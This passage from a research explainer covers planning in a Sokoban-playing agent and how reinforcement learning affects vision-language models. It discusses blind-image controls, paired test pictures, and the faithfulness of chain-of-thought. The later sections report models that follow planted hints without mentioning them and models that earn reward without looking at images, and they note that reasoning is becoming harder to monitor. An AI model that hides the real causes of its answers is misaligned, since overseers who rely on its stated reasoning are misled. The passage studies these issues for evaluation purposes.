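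The evidence so far comes from one trained network, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random starting points. They labeled the channels with an automatic method, which agreed only moderately with their own labels on the first network (an F1 score of 0.74). It found 28 to 36 planning channels in each new network, compared with 38 in the original. The weights that extend routes appeared in all four, and the competition between directions appeared in most. The mechanism therefore recurs across training runs, but all five networks have the same design and play the same game.

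### Does the agent plan?

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them and acts under their influence. The evidence for the third condition is very good. Steering, channel edits and ablation all change what the agent does, mostly in the way expected from the plan.

The evidence that the agent forms plans is nearly as good, except that a plan is supposed to be a sequence of actions and the network stores a map of directions. The map gives the order of pushes along one box's route, but not which box the agent moves first. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how it switches between boxes.

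The evidence for evaluation is the weakest part of the case, and the best of it comes from levels with a trap. Pushing a box onto a target in the mouth of a corridor earns a point immediately, but cuts the agent off from another box and target at the far end. If the agent has to trace a route through the corridor to detect the trap, it should need more time for longer corridors. Bush and colleagues found that, to solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten, and three when it was fourteen.

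They then edited the agent's memory instead of making it wait. In 200 similar levels, none of which the agent solves without a pause, they wrote into the memory that the agent would step into the corridor's mouth, and left the plan for the box unchanged. The agent often moved the box out of the way and solved the level, particularly when the edit was in layer 2. This suggests that the network detects a conflict between two parts of its plan and changes one of them. A learned rule against leaving a box on the agent's own path could produce the same result, without any prediction that the level would become unsolvable. But even that rule would check a planned push against what the agent needs to do later.

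Other results are evidence against a fuller kind of evaluation, in which the agent generates several plans, evaluates them and chooses the best. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of how good each plan is and didn't find one. The waiting time that a level required also didn't correlate with the number of positions that a standard search program examines. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't plan this way. Their caution is justified, because a failed probe is weak evidence that a representation is absent.

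In a more telling experiment from the 2025 paper, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter lacked two, the network chose the shorter. This suggests that it usually chooses short routes because they connect first, not because it compares their lengths.

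This would also explain a result from Bush and colleagues. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent's plan changed in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall, opening a better route, the plan changed in only three of five. An agent that stops searching once it finds a route that works would behave this way.

On this evidence, the agent proposes routes, discards those that hit an obstacle or conflict with the rest of the plan, and keeps one that connects. This is planning if predicting that a route will fail counts as evaluating it, but not if planning requires comparing how good the outcomes are. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and describe the agent as having a learned value function and pursuing a goal through internal reasoning. The activations do favour routes that reach targets, but they don't depend on a route's length, which makes them a poor match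 for a value function in a game where every step lowers the total reward.

An experimenter could test for the fuller kind of evaluation by training the agent on levels where it loses extra points for stepping on certain floor squares. If two routes connect at the same moment and the agent reliably takes the one with the smaller penalty, it must be using more than the order in which routes connect. Editing the agent's representation of a square's penalty should then change which route it takes.

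The 21 unlabeled channels could also affect the agent's behavior in unexpected ways. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as not very useful to the network, but their account doesn't explain why the agent sometimes switches plans when it starts one square away or when an irrelevant obstacle changes shape.

### A board that fits the network

Sokoban and the DRC are unusually well matched. The network has a block of memory for every square, and a push moves a box by one square, just as the weights move an activation by one square. In these later studies, the agents didn't even have to recognise a box in a detailed image. Bush and colleagues gave theirs a symbol for each square, and Taufeeque and colleagues used a single coloured pixel. (The agent of 2019 received small pictures of 8 × 8 pixels for each square.)

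The evidence therefore shows little about how an agent picks out objects. The agent clearly uses relations between boxes, walls and targets, but its channels encode what will happen to any box on a given square, without identifying a particular box.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the findings depend on the network's architecture. One DRC with nine layers and one tick per move solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and another with one layer and nine ticks solved 84.9%. Probes detected both kinds of arrow in each, and steering worked in both. They also tested a residual network, a deep convolutional network with no memory between moves. Its arrows improved from layer to layer instead of from tick to tick. Probes for box pushes were best around layer 10, and probes for the agent's moves around layer 16. Steering worked best in the first layer, where the probes were less accurate. The findings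 therefore don't require a grid-shaped memory, although a residual network still processes the board as a grid.

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC agent on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, but the evidence from this game is much more limited. When they probed the network, they found little sign of the direction labels that had worked in Sokoban. Probing worked better when the labels covered only the next 16 steps, but it was unclear whether the network represented the directions of its moves or only the squares it would visit. The predicted paths often led to a power pill or an edible ghost, and large parts of them changed as the game went on. The researchers call these results very preliminary and report no steering for this game, so it is still unknown whether these paths influence what the agent does.

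## Agents that see images and write out their reasoning

A vision-language model receives a picture and a question and replies in words. Researchers train many of these models with reinforcement learning, and the models often write several paragraphs of reasoning before they answer. Higher scores on visual questions and reasoning that names the right objects do not prove that a model has learned to use the picture. Training on blank pictures can also raise the score, and the written reasoning can leave out something that determined the answer.

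### Rewarding the right answer

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works. The model writes several responses to the same picture and question, and a program gives each response a reward R of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The "advantage" of a response compares its reward with those of the group:

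advantage = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If two of five responses are right, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each right response has an advantage of 1.22, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.82. Training then makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the right responses more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all five are right or all five are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group.

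The reward depends only on the final answer, so a response that misreads the diagram but guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that reads it properly. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, add that a single reward for the whole response doesn't identify which step went wrong, such as one that describes an object that isn't in the picture.

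Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, with GRPO, and its average over eight benchmarks, most of them in mathematics, rose from 38.3% to 53.1%. *Magistral* (2025) describes models that improved on image benchmarks after being trained by reward on text alone, in one case by 12% to 52.1%. So at least some of the improvement on such tests can come from better reasoning about what the model already sees, rather than from better reading of diagrams.

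### Training on grey pictures

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, measured how much of the improvement comes from the training images. They trained the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on geometry questions with the real diagrams, with written captions in their place, with no images, or with plain grey canvases. They tested every model on 601 other questions. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over three runs of each kind.

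| Trained with | Tested with real diagrams | Tested with grey canvases |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.175 | 0.090 |
| Real diagrams | 0.413 | 0.109 |
| Captions | 0.346 | 0.114 |
| No images | 0.312 | 0.105 |
| Grey canvases | 0.299 | 0.104 |

Training on grey canvases produced 52% of the gain that training on real diagrams did. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the figure was 78% (95% interval: 64% to 92%), but this is based on only one run with grey canvases and one with real diagrams.

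The grey-trained model still needs the diagrams at test time, since its score falls from 0.299 to 0.104 without them. Training without diagrams may improve a model's score on a test that includes them, but the model may still do poorly when the test has none.

Blind training must do more than teach the model to state its answer in a form that the marking program can read. Ye and colleagues checked the 497 questions on which the untrained model already gave a readable answer, and grey training still recovered 51% of the gain there.

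Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, ran a similar control on physics problems, using black images for "blind" training. Their test has several versions of each problem. On the text-only version, normal training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B from 9.9% to 18.3%, and blind training raised it to 20.9%. On the version with everything in the image, normal training raised accuracy from 6.4% to 10.8%, and blind training raised it to 13.0%.

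They then deleted some or all of the questions' text to find out what the blind models were learning from. Blind training still raised the score on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, by as much as 26.6 points when a quarter of the text was missing, but the gain was close to zero when all of it was. A model can evidently learn from the wording, the answer options and the usual form of such problems. On some physics tests, however, training with real images helped more than blind training. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports gains from training on corrupted or mismatched images.

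A researcher can also check in advance how much a benchmark depends on its images, by removing them and testing an untrained model. The result needs a correction for guessing:

retention = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

On BLINK, a multiple-choice test of perception, the three-billion-weight model scored 0.493 with images and 0.409 without. Chance is 0.377, so without images the model kept 0.032 of its 0.116 margin above chance, or about 27%. Without the correction for chance, the figure would be 83%. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, the corrected figure is 66% and the uncorrected one is 85%. A high score on MathVerse is therefore much weaker evidence that a model uses the picture than a high score on BLINK.

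### Changing one point in the picture

Blind controls show where an improvement came from, but not which visual skill improved. To find that out, Ye and colleagues built pairs of pictures that differ in one fact. In one example, a plot contains eight labelled points, and the question is "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The lowest point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second picture, K8 is at (6, −1). It is still the lowest point, but the answer to the same question is now 6.

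A model passes the pair only if it gets both pictures right. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer twice, so it always fails, even if it is very good at guessing likely answers. A model that reads the wrong point also fails. If that point's x-coordinate happens to be −1, the model gets the first picture right by luck and the second wrong. A test with only the first picture would have counted this as a success.

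The full set also includes pairs in which a different point becomes the lowest, and pairs in which the picture changes but the answer doesn't. They serve the same purpose as the Sokoban boards with a relevant or an irrelevant extra wall.

The same scene can test three skills, depending on how much help the question gives.

| Skill | What the model receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
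| Cued readout | The name K8 and an arrow marking it | Read the coordinate |
| Find-and-bind | The name K8 | Find K8 and read the coordinate |
| Discovery | "The point with the smallest y-coordinate" | Work out which point that is, find it and read the coordinate |

Ye and colleagues used separate sets of paired plots to find out what the geometry training had improved. Pair accuracy at reading a marked value rose by 0.143 after training on real diagrams and by 0.138 after training on grey canvases. Pair accuracy at finding a named point changed by +0.018 and −0.028, respectively. So the model became better at reading marked values, and could learn this about as well without pictures, but it hardly improved at finding named points.

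Xiang and colleagues use a different kind of matched test, which moves the same facts of a problem from the text into the image. The average accuracy of 15 models fell from 49.2% with everything in the text to 35.8% with everything in the image. More than half of that drop came when the models had to read labels and values from the diagram. A group of 100 high-school students scored 54.0% and 56.0% on the two versions. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

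### A rising score and a falling skill

Longer training on real images can make a model worse at finding things. Ye and colleagues trained the smaller model for 400 steps instead of 100, in two runs. The table shows its score on the geometry benchmark and its pair accuracy at finding named points.

| Step | Benchmark, run 1 | Named points, run 1 | Benchmark, run 2 | Named points, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
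| 0 | 0.175 | 0.455 | 0.175 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.431 | 0.477 | 0.428 | 0.465 |
| 200 | 0.483 | 0.450 | 0.496 | 0.447 |
| 400 | 0.436 | 0.407 | 0.453 | 0.413 |

The final loss is modest, a net 29 of the 600 pairs in the first run and 25 in the second, but both 95% intervals exclude zero. The benchmark alone would not have revealed this loss, because the model got more than twice as many questions right as before training.

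The cause of the loss is unclear because these runs differed from the shorter ones in several ways, including the choice of questions, the reward, and whether training could change the vision encoder (the part of the model that turns a picture into activations). The loss isn't inevitable, since the larger model gained 0.035 on named points after 100 steps with real diagrams.

Three models trained separately on grey canvases shared errors on 40 pictures from pairs that the untrained model had solved, and all three gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. The most common error was answering 1 instead of −1, which might come from dropping the minus sign or misreading the picture by one grid line. Models trained on real diagrams made many of the same errors, so the grey canvases can't be the only cause.

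### Questions that require looking

Ye and colleagues argue that ordinary training questions do little to improve a model's visual perception, because the model can earn reward without that improvement. To test this, they trained the seven-billion-parameter model on 2,880 questions about plots with 8 or 12 points. Half were discovery questions, and half asked for the label of the point. Before this training, the model answered only 0.3% of the questions correctly without the pictures.

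The researchers then tested the model on new plots with 20 points, more than any training plot had. They had also checked that four simple classifiers couldn't distinguish the two pictures in a pair by accidental features such as file size. The table shows accuracy on discovery questions, with each picture scored separately.

| Trained with | Steps | Tested with real plots | Tested with grey canvases |
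|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0 | 0.425 | 0 |
| Real plots | 30 | 0.740 | 0 |
| Grey canvases | 30 | 0.385 | 0 |
| Real plots | 100 | 0.875 | 0 |

The zeros show that every one of these models needs the picture to answer. That includes the untrained model and the one trained on grey canvases, so it can't tell us what any of them learned from pictures. To find that out, we have to compare two models that had different pictures in training and the same real plots in the test. At 30 steps the scores are 0.740 and 0.385. Over four pairs of runs the average difference was 0.354, and it was never below 0.335. (There was no grey-canvas run of 100 steps to set against the 0.875.)

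In the geometry experiment, the same comparison gave 0.413 and 0.299, and the gap was much smaller at the larger size. Both experiments used the same training algorithm, and in both the models relied on pictures during the test. The experiments differed in whether a model could earn its reward without looking at the pictures.

A weakness of the grey-canvas control is that the model had hardly anything to learn from. Because it couldn't see the plots, it almost never answered correctly, and its reward for right answers was only about 3% of the maximum even at step 30. The control shows that the pictures were necessary for earning the reward, but it doesn't show what happens when a model earns the same reward in another way.

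In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues kept the real plots and added a written description of each one, from which the model could often work out the answer. By step 30, this model answered 97% to 99% of its training questions correctly, about as many as the model trained without descriptions. Tested on the 20-point plots alone, it had gained 0.120, compared with 0.323 for the model without descriptions, which had to rely on the plots. I find this the most convincing result in the study because both models had the plots and earned the reward.

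The vision encoder stayed frozen in these runs, so for any given plot, the rest of the model received the same activations before and after training. Those activations must already have contained the information needed to find the lowest point, and training changed how the rest of the model used it.

How far the skill extends is less certain. On plots that the researchers had built before the training questions, pair accuracy at finding named points rose from 0.768 to 0.948. On marked plots and tables in other visual styles, pair accuracy changed by at most 0.053. Training only on these plots also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 0.509 to 0.419. Training on a mixture that was one-third plots avoided that loss and still produced most of the gain in discovery. Nobody has shown the same effect with photographs, where it is harder to rule out that a question can be answered from its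 wording alone.

The study also doesn't show how the model finds the point, but its paired plots would suit activation patching well. An experimenter could copy the activations from the second K8 picture into a run on the first, one region at a time, and check which regions change the answer from −1 to 6.

### Which words depend on the picture

A model trained to reason in words might answer the K8 question by writing that the lowest point is K8, that it lies at (−1, −1), and that the answer is therefore −1. We can treat this text as a record of the steps the model took only if we have evidence that the words depend on the picture and that the answer depends on the words.

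Huang and colleagues test the first of these by hiding the picture. They take a response that the model has already written and go through it token by token. At each position, they compare the model's probabilities for the next token with the real picture, p, and with an uninformative version of it, p′:

D = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / p′(w))

The sum runs over all the tokens w that could come next. Suppose the next word is "25", an angle from the diagram, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 with the picture and 0.1 without. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, D is 1.76, which means the word depends heavily on the picture. At another position the next word is "so", with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.78. D is then about 0.001, because the picture hardly changes the prediction.

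Only a small fraction of tokens in responses to MathVerse questions had a high D, and many of these were numbers, geometric terms and logical connectives. Huang and colleagues then changed the training to use only the 40% of tokens with the highest D in each response. This raised the model's average over eight benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.1%, while choosing 40% at random gave 54.8%. High-D tokens therefore seem to matter more for learning than randomly chosen ones.

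A low D is harder to interpret, because the earlier part of the response remains when the picture is removed. Once the model has written that K8 is at (−1, −1), it can copy the −1 into its final answer without the picture. D for the copied −1 would be near zero, even though the number originally came from the picture. A high D doesn't mean that the model read the picture correctly, since a misreading also depends on the picture.

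*Faithful-MR1* (2026) uses a narrower version of the test, which hides only the part of the image relevant to the question. It also describes a failure that such tests can't detect on their own, in which a model identifies the evidence correctly but then fails to use it or contradicts it later in the same response. A right answer may also follow from a wrong description of the image. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) finds that the accuracy of the answers corresponds only weakly to the accuracy of what the reasoning says about the image.

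### Changing the reasoning

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning and letting the model continue. They can cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer at once, or insert a mistake and see whether it carries through to the answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models and found that the effect varied a great deal from task to task. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model didn't need the missing text. Such cases may become more common, since frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also links better base models to better reasoning without written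 steps.

Some models include pieces of the image in their reasoning alongside words. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) altered the words and the image pieces separately. Altering the words changed the answers considerably, while altering the image pieces left them nearly the same. A model's answer may therefore depend very little on the image pieces in its reasoning, even when they show the relevant part of the picture.

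Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, point out two problems with editing a model's reasoning. Edited reasoning is unusual input for the model, much as a blurred frame is for an Atari agent, and something hidden inside the model could produce both the text and the answer. Another problem is that if a researcher replaces bad reasoning with good reasoning that ends in the right answer, the model may simply copy that answer. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, therefore also inserted the answer by itself, and this sometimes helped more than the full explanation.

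### Planting a hint

In another test, the researcher leaves the text unedited and asks the model a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Young ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions, all in text. When a hint changed a model's answer, the share of responses that acknowledged its influence ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 53.9% of hints that appealed to someone's opinion and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. These rates are approximate because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of judging this gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same responses.

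A hint can be part of an image. Balasubramanian and colleagues asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera. Each object had a coloured box around it, and in some pictures they made one box thicker. Models trained by reward mentioned such cues far more often than other models did, but they mentioned visual cues less often than written ones. Some responses showed signs of the cue's influence without mentioning the cue. In one, the model wrote that the refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than the door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer.

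A model that mentions a cue is not necessarily less likely to follow it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures of coloured polygons and asked questions such as what colour the eight-sided one was. They used 50 scenes that the model got right without any cue. When marks in the image pointed to a wrong colour, the model chose that colour in 44 scenes and mentioned no cue in 40 of them. When a written hint pointed to the same wrong colour as the marks, the model chose that colour in 49 scenes but failed to mention any cue in only six.

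The model became much more open in its written reasoning, but it was wrong more often. Most of the increase in openness came from mentioning the written hint, and only eight of the 49 wrong responses mentioned the marks. In 40 matched scenes, explicitly asking the model for visual evidence and any cues reduced silent errors from six to none, but it still chose the wrong colour in 39. Results varied between models. Of the four tested on polygons, three made more errors overall but fewer silent ones.

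Hint tests are therefore better at showing that written reasoning is incomplete than that it is complete. If a hint changes the answer and the text never mentions it, the text has left out a cause, but text that does mention the hint may still leave out other causes.

### Following a coordinate through the text

Combining paired pictures with edited reasoning can test a specific claim, such as that the model finds K8, writes down its position and uses what it wrote. A good question for this test asks for the sum of the x-coordinates of the lowest and highest points, because the sum doesn't appear in the text until the model works it out. If K8 is the lowest point, at x = −1, and the highest point is at x = 3, the answer is 2.

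The experimenter first swaps in the picture with K8 at 6 and lets the model write a new response. If the written position changes to (6, −1), the position the model writes depends on the picture. The experimenter then returns to the first picture, waits for the model to write K8's position, changes the −1 in the text to 6, and lets the model continue. If the model answers 9, it used the written number, and if it answers 2, it either used the picture again or had already computed the sum.

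As a control, the experimenter adds the position of a point that the question doesn't involve to the text, then makes the same kind of edit to it. Suppose that over 100 scenes the edit to K8 produces the predicted sum 88 times, and the edit to the irrelevant point changes the answer only four times. Together with the result of swapping the pictures, this would be good evidence that the model's answer depends on a position it read from the plot and wrote down. If the edit to K8 produced the predicted sum only 10 times and the model otherwise kept answering 2, the written position would be accurate but weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.
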